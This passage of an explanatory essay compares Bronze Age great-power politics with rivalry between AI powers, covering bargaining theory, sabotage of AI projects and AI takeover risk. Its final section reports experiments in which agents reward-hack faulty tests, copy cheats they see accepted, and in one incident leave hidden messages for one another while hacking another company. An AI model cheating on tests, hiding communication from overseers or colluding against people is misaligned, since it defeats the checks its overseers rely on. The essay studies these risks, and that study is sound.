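He adds a state to his list when it appears in the histories of the established great powers and removes it when it disappears from every state's histories, including its own. He reserves the label "hegemonic" for years when the other states deferred to the strongest one.

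In *Comparing World-Systems*, Chase-Dunn, Inoue and Welch (2017) used these codes in a statistical study of cities and empires. They note that the codes rest on Wilkinson's judgement of how strong each state was. Another historian could read the same accounts and choose different labels.

| Years (BCE) | Label | Great powers on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1450 | Multipolar | Egypt, Hatti, Mitanni, Babylonia; also Kizzuwadna, in south-eastern Anatolia, until 1470 |
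| 1440–1430 | Unipolar | Egypt |
| 1420–1410 | Bipolar | Egypt, Mitanni |
| 1400 | Unipolar | Egypt |
| 1390 | Multipolar | Egypt, Mitanni, Hatti, Babylonia, Elam |
| 1380–1360 | Hegemonic | Egypt |
| 1350 | Unipolar | Egypt |
| 1340 | Bipolar | Egypt, Hatti |
| 1330–1320 | Multipolar | Egypt, Hatti, Assyria, Babylonia, Elam; also Mitanni in 1330 |
| 1310 | Unipolar | Hatti |
| 1300 | Multipolar | Egypt, Hatti, Assyria, Elam |
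| 1290–1280 | Bipolar | Egypt, Hatti |
| 1270–1210 | Tripolar | Egypt, Hatti, Assyria |
| 1200 | Multipolar | Egypt, Hatti, Assyria, Babylonia |
| 1190 | Bipolar | Egypt, Babylonia |
| 1180–1140 | Tripolar | Egypt, Elam, and Babylonia until 1160, then Assyria |
| 1130–1120 | Multipolar | Egypt, Elam, Assyria, Babylonia |
| 1110–1060 | Unipolar | Assyria |
| 1050–930 | Multipolar | Assyria; Egypt (as two kingdoms until 960); Babylonia until 950; Philistia 1040–980; Tyre from 990; Israel from 970 |
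| 920–900 | Tripolar | Egypt, Assyria, Tyre |
| 890 | Multipolar | Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia, Tyre |
| 880–830 | Unipolar | Assyria |
| 820–750 | Multipolar | Urartu, up to four kingdoms in Egypt and Nubia, Assyria from 810; at times Damascus, Israel, Arpad, Babylonia and Tyre |
| 740–730 | Unipolar | Assyria |
| 720 | Multipolar | Assyria, Elam, Babylonia, Tyre, Urartu, Phrygia, and four kingdoms in Egypt and Nubia |
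| 710–700 | Unipolar | Assyria |

Multipolarity is the most common label, with 36 of the 81 snapshots. Unipolarity has 21, tripolarity 15, bipolarity six and hegemony three.

One state led the rest about as often before 1200 (eight of 30 snapshots, or 27 per cent) as from 1200 onwards (16 of 51, or 31 per cent). Chase-Dunn and colleagues suggest treating the labels as a rough scale of centralisation, from 0 for nonpolar to 6 for empire. The average on that scale falls from about 2.5 before 1200 to 2.1 afterwards, but the steps aren't equal, so such a small change doesn't mean much. The identity of the leader changed far more. It was Egypt seven times and Hatti once before 1200, and always Assyria from then on.

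### Was Egypt a hegemon?

Wilkinson classes Egypt as hegemonic in three snapshots, all from the reign of Amenhotep III, when the brotherhood of Great Kings was at its height. Amenhotep fought only one campaign, in Nubia, and otherwise relied on Nubian gold and dynastic marriages. Wilkinson thinks the other kings were bandwagoning, or siding with the strongest power instead of resisting it. The evidence for these decades is thin. For the decade before 1360, he writes that "nothing noteworthy is recorded" and keeps his previous label.

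If he is right, brotherhood was compatible with hegemony, because kings could call one another equals while following Egypt's lead in practice. The one-way traffic in brides fits this quite well. But *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) defines hegemony as effective control by one state over another's foreign policy. Egypt had such control over its vassals in Canaan, but nothing in the letters suggests that it had it over Babylon or Mitanni.

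Whether hegemony came mostly before or after the collapse depends on the definition. Under Wilkinson's definition, the region had a hegemon only before the collapse, and Assyria was not a hegemon in any of his snapshots. Kaufman and colleagues allow a state to be hegemon over part of a system, so they would count Assyria as hegemon over much of Syria in the ninth century. Under their definition, hegemony came mostly after the collapse.

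On either view, Egypt's lead was long over by the time Hatti fell. It ended in the 1340s, when Akhenaten was busy with religious reform and Suppiluliuma I was conquering Syria.

### Four great powers again by 1130

The coded list of great powers changes most sharply in 1190, when only Egypt and Babylonia remain. Hatti is gone. Assyria is also missing, because a Babylonian army had just beaten it and a Babylonian-backed pretender had taken its throne. Elam joins the list in 1180, and Assyria returns in 1150. By 1130 there are four great powers, as in 1200, with Elam in Hatti's place.

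Measured by the number of great powers, the crisis lasted two generations, because Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia had kept their governments. Trade took much longer to recover. Cline puts the revival of the Mediterranean network about four centuries after the collapse.

The system was multipolar again from 1050 to 930, the longest run in the series, but its members were weaker. Egypt had split between kings at Tanis in the north and the chief priests of the god Amun at Thebes in the south, and it had lost Nubia and its gold. Babylonia suffered famines and invasions. Philistia was a league of five coastal cities, and a state of that size would have been another state's vassal in the fourteenth century.

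The multipolar label for this run also depends on which powers are counted. Wilkinson counts the two halves of Egypt as two great powers. Israel's place on the list rests heavily on the Bible, and archaeologists disagree about how large its kingdom was. If we count Egypt once and leave out Philistia and Israel, only five of the 13 snapshots stay multipolar, and the other eight become tripolar. But none of these changes gives any state the lead, so it is safer to say that no state dominated the region from 1050 to 930 than to say that the region was multipolar.

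### The peoples who gained

The Phoenician cities profited from Egypt's retreat. In about 1070 the Egyptian court had to bargain and pay for goods that these ports had once handed over as tribute. The rulers of Sidon refounded Tyre on an island, where it was easier to defend, and Wilkinson counts their joint state as a great power from 990. Its king Hiram I made a trade treaty with Solomon of Israel, and together they built a fleet on the Red Sea, which broke Egypt's monopoly there. Tyre later set up a series of fortified ports to the west, and by tradition its colonists founded Carthage in 814.

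Arameans from the Syrian desert gained territory. An Aramean usurper took the throne of Babylon in 1067. By about 1000 Arameans ruled Damascus and had taken the city of Til Barsip, on the Euphrates, from one of Hatti's small successor kingdoms. Other successor kingdoms later fell to the Arameans too. By 800 Hazael of Damascus had subjugated Israel, Judah and much of Philistia.

Ramesses III settled defeated Libyan invaders in Egypt as soldiers and slaves. In 945 BC Shoshenq, a Libyan chief who commanded the Egyptian army, took the throne, and 20 years later he defeated Judah and Israel.

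The events around 1200 were only part of the cause. Tyre joined the list of great powers two centuries after Hatti fell, and Damascus nearly four centuries after. Both benefited more directly from Egypt's loss of its empire in the Levant and from Assyria's troubles in the eleventh and tenth centuries. Aramean nomads were pressing on Babylonia as early as the 1340s, so the fall of Hatti didn't set them moving, though it did remove the strongest army in northern Syria.

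### Assyria after 1130

Assyria was the first of the old kingdoms to expand again. Tiglath-pileser I, who became king in about 1115, fought north towards Lake Van and west to Lebanon, and made vassals of Byblos, Sidon and Arvad. He raided as far as Babylon but did not hold it. His neighbours resisted him one at a time and lost. Wilkinson codes Assyria as the only great power from 1110 to 1060.

That label seems too strong for the first few years. Nebuchadnezzar I of Babylon had defeated Elam so thoroughly that it ceased to be a power for nearly 300 years, and Babylonians were still raiding Assyria in the 1090s.

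Tiglath-pileser recorded 28 campaigns across the Euphrates against the Arameans, so probably none of them was decisive. After his death, both Assyria and Babylonia spent much of the next century fending off Aramean attacks. In the 1050s Shamshi-Adad IV, with Babylonian help, overthrew the king of Assyria in a civil war, and Assyria's lead was gone.

Regular campaigns resumed only under Ashur-dan II, who became king in 934. Half a century later Ashurnasirpal II was using terror to extract tribute and forced labour between Lake Van and the Mediterranean coast. He also built up a central bureaucracy, which his son Shalmaneser III used to turn some of the tribute-paying states into provinces with Assyrian governors.

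Shalmaneser's victims did organise against him. A group of north Syrian kingdoms fought him in 858, and he subdued them within three years. In 853 a larger coalition met him at Qarqar, on the Orontes. Damascus, Hamath and Israel led it, and Egypt, Byblos and several others sent troops. The coalition fought him again in 849, 848 and 845. It dissolved after Hazael seized power in Damascus and went to war with Israel. Shalmaneser then attacked Damascus, which was now without allies, and ravaged its land but did not take the city. Israel and Tyre paid him tribute.

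A revolt at home in 827 undid much of this. Shalmaneser's successor had to accept a position beneath the king of Babylon to restore order, and the western subjects broke away. Assyria does not appear on the list for 820. For most of the next 70 years its most dangerous rival was Urartu, a new kingdom around Lake Van.

Tiglath-pileser III seized the throne in 745 and rebuilt Assyrian power on a firmer basis. He drove Urartu out of northern Syria, took its ally Arpad after a three-year siege, and annexed both Arpad and Damascus. In 729 he took the throne of Babylon himself. Assyrian kings had long carried off defeated peoples to work in Assyria. Tiglath-pileser also settled them in other rebellious regions, where they made it harder for the inhabitants to unite against him. The Great Kings of the Late Bronze Age had seldom managed to absorb what they conquered, and this policy at least partly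 solved that problem.

Wilkinson's series stops in 700 BC, a date he calls arbitrary, with Assyria in the lead. Assyria conquered Egypt in 671 but held it only briefly. The Babylonians and the Medes, a people from western Iran, destroyed the Assyrian empire between 614 and 609.

### Why its neighbours failed to stop it

Under the usual theory of the balance of power, rivals should band together against a rising power. Kaufman and colleagues, whose book includes a chapter on Assyria by Kaufman and Wohlforth, found that in the ancient and non-European systems they studied, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They offer several reasons, and the Syrian wars illustrate most of them.

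Resistance to a rising power benefits every state that power threatens, including those that don't fight, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. A state may also fear a weaker enemy next door more than a stronger one far away. Damascus, for example, had taken Israel's land east of the Jordan. When Adad-nirari III of Assyria marched into Syria in 796 BC, Joash of Israel paid him tribute, broke free of Damascus and won the land back, which made sense for Israel but badly undermined any common front against Assyria.

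The rising power can encourage such divisions. When Damascus and Israel formed a new alliance against Assyria in the 730s, they spent part of their strength attacking Judah, whose king favoured the Assyrians. In 745 Assyria's king, Tiglath-pileser III, had raided Babylonia but left its king, Nabonassar, on the throne, and made him more secure by beating the Aramean and Chaldean tribes that troubled him.

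Kaufman and colleagues also think that a growing empire is hard to stop unless other empires of similar size exist, because coalitions of small states tend to break up. The Qarqar coalition did break up, and Wilkinson counts it as a failure. But it lasted at least eight years, and Shalmaneser had to come back three times. While it held, it seems to have kept him from subduing southern Syria.

Administration mattered as well. If an empire can turn conquered land into more soldiers and taxes, each victory makes the next one easier. Rivals might copy its methods, but powerful people at home resist reforms that hurt them. Small kingdoms with insecure rulers were badly placed to overcome that resistance.

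Wilkinson's own tally supports the theory even less. He examines seven occasions between 1500 and 700 BC when one state rose above the rest. On two, other states sided with it. On four, its opponents resisted separately. On the last, a coalition formed in time against Sargon II of Assyria but was defeated. The leading state later lost ground six times, never because of a coalition. Egypt turned inward twice, Hatti faced rebellions, and Assyria had three civil wars.

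### A third ending, a change of members or a delay

Hatti certainly ended in collapse, a third outcome distinct from a lasting balance or conquest by a hegemon. After 1200 BC, no state in Anatolia appears on the list of great powers until Phrygia in 720 BC, a gap too long for any dispute over dates to close.

This gap barely shows in the codes because of where Wilkinson draws the system's boundary. He includes only areas where powers are trying to extend or defend their influence, and he says that the area shrank when Anatolian power disappeared. His count of two great powers in 1190 therefore covers only the smaller area. If he had kept Anatolia and added Greece, the damage would look much worse. Even so, Egypt and Babylonia survived, so the order had not ended entirely.

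For the region as a whole, the codes best fit the view that the collapse changed which states were powers but still left several of them. Moving an event by ten years might add or remove one snapshot, such as the bipolar one in 1190, but it would not change the general pattern. Elam's dates could be off by more. Wilkinson follows a recent chronology that puts the Elamite king Humban-numena at 1350–1340, while older ones put him between about 1300 and 1266. If the older dates are right, Elam's revival would fall in the thirteenth century, and some of the seven tripolar snapshots before 1200 might become multipolar.

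As they stand, the seven snapshots show that the order which collapsed was not clearly multipolar. For 70 years it had consisted of Egypt, Hatti and Assyria, with Babylonia playing a lesser part. The view that membership changed depends most on judgement about which states count as great powers, particularly after 1050, when the standard for inclusion seems to drop.

The case that collapse delayed hegemony is weaker. It requires that some state was on its way to dominance around 1200 and that the collapse stopped it. Assyria is the only real candidate, but before Hatti fell, Assyria had already lost Babylonia and its king Tukulti-Ninurta I had been murdered. On the lower Assyrian chronology he died only a few years before Hatti fell, so this point depends on the dates. Less than a century after Hatti's fall, Assyria was in the lead anyway. The long interruption came later, between 1060 and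 880, and Wilkinson attributes the loss of Assyria's lead to civil war.

The collapse may have let the Arameans into northern Syria, and they may then have held Assyria back for more than a century. But drought and Assyria's internal quarrels may explain the setback just as well.

Palmisano's *Empire Strikes Back* gives some support to the idea that the collapse delayed hegemony. It compares how Assyria governed its territory before 935 and after 883, and finds the institutions similar enough to belong to one continuous development. On that evidence, the later kings resumed a project that their predecessors had begun. Edmonds's *Triumph and Betrayal* (2025) makes Assyria's later rise look much less inevitable. It reconstructs the years from 935 to 745, including newly identified kings, and describes internal conflicts, sudden changes of policy and rival visions of what Assyria should become.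 If Assyrian hegemony was still uncertain in the ninth century, we cannot say that the collapse merely delayed it.

The collapse may even have made it easier for Assyria to dominate. In the thirteenth century, an Assyrian king expanding west across the Euphrates faced Hatti, and behind it Egypt. Shalmaneser III later faced Carchemish, Hamath and Damascus, with a divided Egypt sending a contingent. If Kaufman and colleagues are right that only empires of similar size can reliably stop an empire, the fall of Hatti removed the most effective obstacle to Assyrian expansion.

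Boundaries make little difference to this argument, but it relies more on judgement than the other two do, because it depends on what would have happened without the collapse and on whether Assyria's later power counts as hegemony. The first ruler to hold all of Anatolia, Assyria, Babylonia and Egypt was a king of Persia. Aissaoui dates the start of Persian rule in Egypt to about 525 BC, more than six and a half centuries after Hatti fell. In 1200 BC there was no Persian kingdom whose expansion the collapse could have delayed.

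## How rival AI powers could ruin one another

As far as anyone can tell, the Great Kings did not bring Hatti down by fighting one another. Some writers on AI fear that rivals with advanced AI could ruin each other. A rival AI power could be a state or company that uses AI while people still make the decisions, or an AI system that pursues its own aims whether or not people approve. The same theory of bargaining applies to both kinds, but they differ in what they could promise their rivals and in how their ruin would affect everyone else.

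### Fighting when a deal would cost less

Two rivals who know roughly how a war would end could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rivals so often fail to do this, and writers on AI have since used his answer.

He imagines two people who can split $100 any way they agree on. If they can't agree, each pays $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them on average, which is $50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

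More generally, call the whole prize 1. If side A would win with chance p, and war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, then A expects p − a from war and B expects 1 − p − b. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between

p − a and p + b

Since war always brings losses, there is always some division of the prize that both sides prefer to fighting, and greater losses widen the range of such divisions. This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. A throne is hard to divide, but Fearon points out that rivals can usually pay compensation or add other issues to the bargain.

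The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about p. If both people are certain they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and revealing a real strength may destroy it. This would be a serious problem with advanced AI, because a company that proved to a rival how capable its newest system was might also show the rival what to copy or how to defend against it.

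### When one side is about to pull ahead

Rivals can also go to war without any secrets or mistakes. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and a war this year would settle who gets both. A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year but will be 0.8 next year. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

| What happens | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
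| B attacks this year | 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| A gives B everything this year, then uses its new strength | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| A takes only 0.3 in both years | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

Both sides prefer the outcome in the last row to war. But next year B would expect only 0.1 from fighting, so A could demand 0.9. Nobody can force A to settle for 0.3. Even if A offers B the whole of this year's prize now, B's total is only 1.1. B can get 1.3 by attacking, so it attacks.

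B compares 2(1 − p₁) − b from war with 1 + (1 − p₂ − b) from peace. The damage b that war does to B cancels out, so B attacks whenever p₂ is greater than 2p₁, that is, when A's chance of winning will more than double. The damage matters only when it is very high, because A can't demand more than the whole of next year's prize. In this example, B would accept even the worst peace if the damage were more than 0.4.

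Fearon's own version goes on indefinitely, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before. The declining side then attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9 and the same costs, A's chance has to rise only from 0.3 to 0.34. Even this small loss matters because B would suffer it in every later period, and A can compensate B only in the first.

Both sides in this model understand each other perfectly. The declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack later.

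An advantage in striking first can also make peace unstable. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking rather than defending raises A's chance of winning by more than a + b, no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack. When a and b, the two sides' losses from fighting, are 0.1 each, a gap above 0.2 is enough. Fearon doubts that statesmen have often faced such an extreme case, even in 1914. He thinks smaller advantages make other disputes more dangerous by narrowing the range of safe deals.

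### States that race for advanced AI

*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a blog post, discusses how one country would react to news that another was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Even if the AGI obeyed its owners completely, as the post assumes, the neighbours of the country building it would have good reason to worry.

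In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would sabotage a state's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They expect that a state could reach it by handing AI research over to AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that can do first-rate AI research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year. The leading state might then find a way to locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, leaving the others unable to retaliate. In Fearon's terms, p, the leading state's chance of winning a war, could rise steeply before the two sides had time to negotiate.

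The leading state could use such a system to dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals would have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for dominance must expect its rivals to disable its AI before it is finished.

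A rival would probably begin with espionage. It could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data, damage the model or make its chips fail more often. After that it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that a datacentre relies on, and finally the datacentre itself with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building the datacentre underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders could still sabotage the project.

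If MAIM works as intended, it ruins AI projects but spares the countries that own them. It might also delay superintelligence long enough for states to agree on inspections. To keep sabotage from growing into war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states declare in advance how they would respond to each kind of attack and build large datacentres far from cities. It also suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's site and report whether it was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

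Fearon's model partly supports this idea, since sabotage can prevent the shift in power that would make a war worth fighting. A rising state can also protect itself by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon thinks states once did this when they gained territory and compensated their rivals for it. A state that slowed its AI project and admitted inspectors would be doing something similar.

But the threat works only if rivals discover the project in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how the race might end, describes a state that builds superintelligence in secret. In another scenario, rivals find the project, but the leading state calms them with token concessions while it continues in private. The essay compares this to the Soviet biological weapons programme, where two years passed between a defector's revelations and the first foreign inspections. With superintelligence,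 a delay of even a few months might be too long for rivals to stop the project.

Timing makes MAIM more fragile than nuclear deterrence. A state with missiles hidden at sea can punish an attack after it happens, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does. Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict even without interference, so a state might not realise that its project had been sabotaged. It would then blame bad luck and try again. An open attack makes the threat clear, but it is also much more likely to provoke retaliation.

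In the two-year example, the declining side did not attack because it would have suffered very heavy losses. A state that can cripple a rival's datacentre through sabotage, with little loss to itself, has less reason to hesitate, even when it has mistaken an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. Inspections might prevent some of these mistakes, but they require cooperation, which a race tends to destroy.

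### AI systems with aims of their own

AI systems might be able to make deals that no king or president could. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that an AI could copy itself and let a rival examine the copy to learn its goals and commitments. If that would expose a weakness, each side could have a copy inspect the other's and report back only the facts needed for a bargain. Two systems could also agree to a "value handshake", in which they build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the two-year example, such a successor could hold A to its promise of 0.3.

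Even so, Clifton does not think greater ability guarantees peace. A system that takes time to make itself easier to inspect could fall behind. AI systems may also be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves or understand a rival's inner workings. If so, early AGIs might be little better than people at making trustworthy promises, which is worrying because their relative power could also be changing fastest then. Some systems might always be too complex to check, so a rival could find out how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

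Firm promises can even cause a war when two sides make them separately. Suppose each AI in Fearon's $100 example can either bind itself to take no less than $60 or stay flexible. Two flexible systems split the money evenly. A firm system gets $60 from a flexible one, which keeps $40. Two firm systems fight, and each expects to get $30. If each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to be firm, it does best by being firm. Both may reason this way and end up fighting, although neither wanted a war and both can keep their word perfectly.

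Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might go further and rewrite its own goals to become a better bargainer. This would work only if other systems could see those goals at least partly. The change could make its threats, as well as its promises, more believable. Clifton warns that small improvements in the ability to commit could lead to more threats and greater losses, even if perfect commitment would solve much of the problem.

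Clifton also describes some possible safeguards. Systems could agree in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands clashed. Designers could also give an AI a "surrogate goal" of preventing something harmless, such as the simulation of clouds. The AI would respond to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat against something its owners valued, but an enemy that carried out the threat would do little damage. These ideas depend on designers thinking about bargaining before their systems start to do it.

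Training could also produce AIs that are unusually willing to fight. If developers reward an AI for doing better than its opponents, it can gain by hurting them even if it also does itself some harm. An AI that had learned to value a rival's losses would see less downside to war, so it would accept fewer deals to avoid it. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI would see no downside to conflict at all, but milder versions of this attitude would still make war more likely.

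*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives a broader classification, with three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, AI systems share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate in ways that harm people. The paper's risk factors include hidden information, commitment problems, selection pressures and networks that spread failures. Collusion matters here because a theory of how AI systems could avoid war with one another also explains how they could combine against us.

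### Losing what both sides depend on

Rivals could also ruin each other by destroying something they share. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an essay for Marine Corps University Press, opens with a fictional example. In 2030 an American AGI takes control of the country's defences, arguing that nothing else can stop its Chinese counterpart. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and strikes. Neither is allowed to harm people directly, but they destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. Neither country knows who won, and people survive with roughly seventeenth-century technology.

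This story is no evidence that such a war is likely, but it describes mutual ruin clearly. It follows Fearon's logic, in which one side suddenly gains an advantage and the other acts before that advantage becomes permanent. The rule against harming people doesn't protect them because they depend on the machines that the two systems destroy.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain how that dependence could grow. Companies and armies that refuse to use AI fall behind those that do, so each hands over a few more decisions. Eventually AI runs supply chains and essential services, and people have lost the skills to run them without it. Shutting it down would then mean shutting down much of the economy. MAIM would also become more dangerous if the datacentres a rival wanted to disable also kept hospitals or food deliveries running.

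Rival AI powers could depend on the same suppliers even while they are enemies. Taiwan is central to producing AI chips, and a war there could cut off both sides' supply. A Great King who lost his source of tin could at least melt down old bronze, but a datacentre operator who needs newer chips can't make them from old ones.

Competition can also lead humans to lose control of AI without any attack. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of their AI if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Each rival may think its own risk is worth taking, but if five rivals each take an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 41 per cent,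 and all five would bear the consequences.

### Deals, a single winner or parity

Fearon's theory also gives grounds for optimism, because a deal that suits both sides always exists under his basic assumptions. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from nature that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually avoid catastrophe because they come to help, stay away from or ignore one another. Many animals do live like this, but we mostly observe the arrangements that lasted. Animals also gain new abilities slowly, so their rivals have time to adapt. We can therefore learn little from them about an opponent that might become far stronger within a year.

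Others expect one power to win before several can ruin one another. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a large enough lead would let one state disarm the rest with little retaliation, and that no state would leave such a lead unused for long. Its author gives these personal estimates of what the leading project will attempt:

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Both together |
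|---|---|---|---|
| One state in control | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Several powers sharing control | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The author assigns the remaining 58 per cent to catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses control of its future, mainly because AI takes over while states are competing or failing to cooperate. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is useful. Trying to win alone requires speed and secrecy, which leave less time for safety and make rivals more likely to attack, so a race that seems likely to produce one winner can still end with every state losing.

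The essay has no separate category for an outcome in which states cripple each other and humanity stays in charge. It says that a global nuclear war might set civilisation back by decades or centuries, and that people would then probably face the same choice again. On that view, mutual ruin would only delay the outcome, much as some have argued that the Bronze Age collapse only delayed Assyrian domination.

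A third possibility is that evenly matched rivals would restrain one another. Egypt and Hatti made peace once each had accepted that it could not destroy the other. In the two-year example, if A starts with an even chance of winning, B never has reason to attack, because A's chance can't more than double. But in Fearon's longer version, with the same costs and discount, a rise in A's chance from 0.5 to 0.56 is enough to give B a reason. Parity is much safer if both sides expect it to last, but progress in AI could change the balance much faster than a new army could in the thirteenth century BCE.

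### What people would gain or lose

A war that is bad for the AI systems fighting it may not be equally bad for people, and Clifton distinguishes the two kinds of harm. If two misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with what people want, crippled each other, neither could rule, and people might have a second chance to build something safer. Before that, the rivals might compete for human help, as the Great Kings competed for vassals in Syria. That competition could also put people in danger, as it did the vassals whose towns the armies fought over.

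The fall of a ruler has sometimes helped the people he ruled. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) gives the example of Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent, infant deaths by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Somalia had also improved relative to its neighbours on most measures. Its dictatorship had taken more from people than it gave them, and local authorities proved more responsive.

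People would gain from the fall of AI rulers only if they could live without the systems those rulers controlled. An early conflict might destroy some datacentres but leave farms, power stations and trained workers in place. After decades of the dependence on AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a similar conflict could cause mass starvation. Kemp himself expects future collapses to be far worse than past ones. Survivors who still knew how to build advanced AI could also start the race again.

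Peace between AI systems might be no better for us than war between them. In Fearon's model, a side that has a 5 per cent chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting expects to end up worse off from war, so it would accept a settlement that gave it nothing. If people were that weak, two AIs could strike a bargain that benefited both of them and left us out. We would have more reason to welcome such a deal if the systems cared about people for reasons other than our bargaining power, or if we had secured a place in it while we still had something to offer.

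### The Bronze Age in writing about AI

Few authors have used the Bronze Age collapse to discuss AI, and none of those below applies it in detail to rival AI powers. RealClearHistory's *The Parabolic Collapse Scenario* (2024) makes the most direct comparison. It contrasts the loss of advanced technologies after the collapse with the present, when AI, biotechnology and autonomous systems are developing faster than societies can adapt. It also warns of migration, scarce resources and war between great nations. AI is only one of the many dangers it covers, so the comparison is too broad to explain how rival AI systems might behave.

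Kemp comes closer to a general theory. In the introduction to *Goliath's Curse*, he calls the Late Bronze Age "a Mediterranean microcosm of our contemporary world" because its diverse states had close political and trade ties. He also lists uncontrolled AI among today's threats and traces such threats partly to arms races between competing countries and companies. But he doesn't argue there that the Great Kings' rivalry resembled an AI race. *The end of the Bronze Age*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the period as a general example of sudden collapse, with disease, migration and civil war making one another worse.

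This scarcity may reflect the limits of the comparison. Writers on AI deterrence more often draw on nuclear rivalry, in which states knew they could deliberately destroy one another. The Bronze Age evidence is more relevant to how a network of states fails when its members are under strain. The kings left no record of deciding whether to stop a rival from inventing something that could end their rule.

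## What experiments show about failures spreading among AI agents

Researchers can study how failures spread among AI agents by introducing a fault into a group of them and counting how many it affects. An agent is a program, built on a language model such as GPT or Claude, that works through a task with little human direction. In most of the experiments below, the agents worked on the same team or shared a computer system. In a few, language models played rival states.

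Several AI agents can fail together in three ways. They may copy bad behaviour from one another. They may share a weakness, so one event harms them all, just as one drought could hurt both Hatti and Ugarit. Or one may depend on another that fails, as a kingdom might depend on a neighbour's grain.

### Copying a cheat

The best evidence on copying comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the rules forbade rigging the code to produce the answer the test expected.

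When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then formed teams whose members could see one another's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, before anyone had submitted code, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Once the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 per cent of the agents who saw this cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

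Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat still broke the rule. Vaid thinks acceptance works as a kind of permission. But even a rejected cheat shows other agents a way past a test that they can't pass without cheating.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but their warnings held it to 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Vaid planted only the first cheater, so other things that neighbours had in common may explain part of that gap. But the smaller experiments,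 in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, leave little doubt that agents copied the cheating they saw.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These agents were colleagues with no reason to distrust one another's code, and a cheat did not stop any of them from working. The cheating spread more like a bad habit than like kingdoms falling one after another. Vaid did not test rivals, but rival powers might also copy a dangerous shortcut that seemed to work. A company might skip its safety tests after seeing a competitor skip them and lose no customers, much as an agent might cheat after seeing another agent's cheat accepted.

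Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents found an unintended way to leave one another messages, and one agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

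### Weaknesses in common

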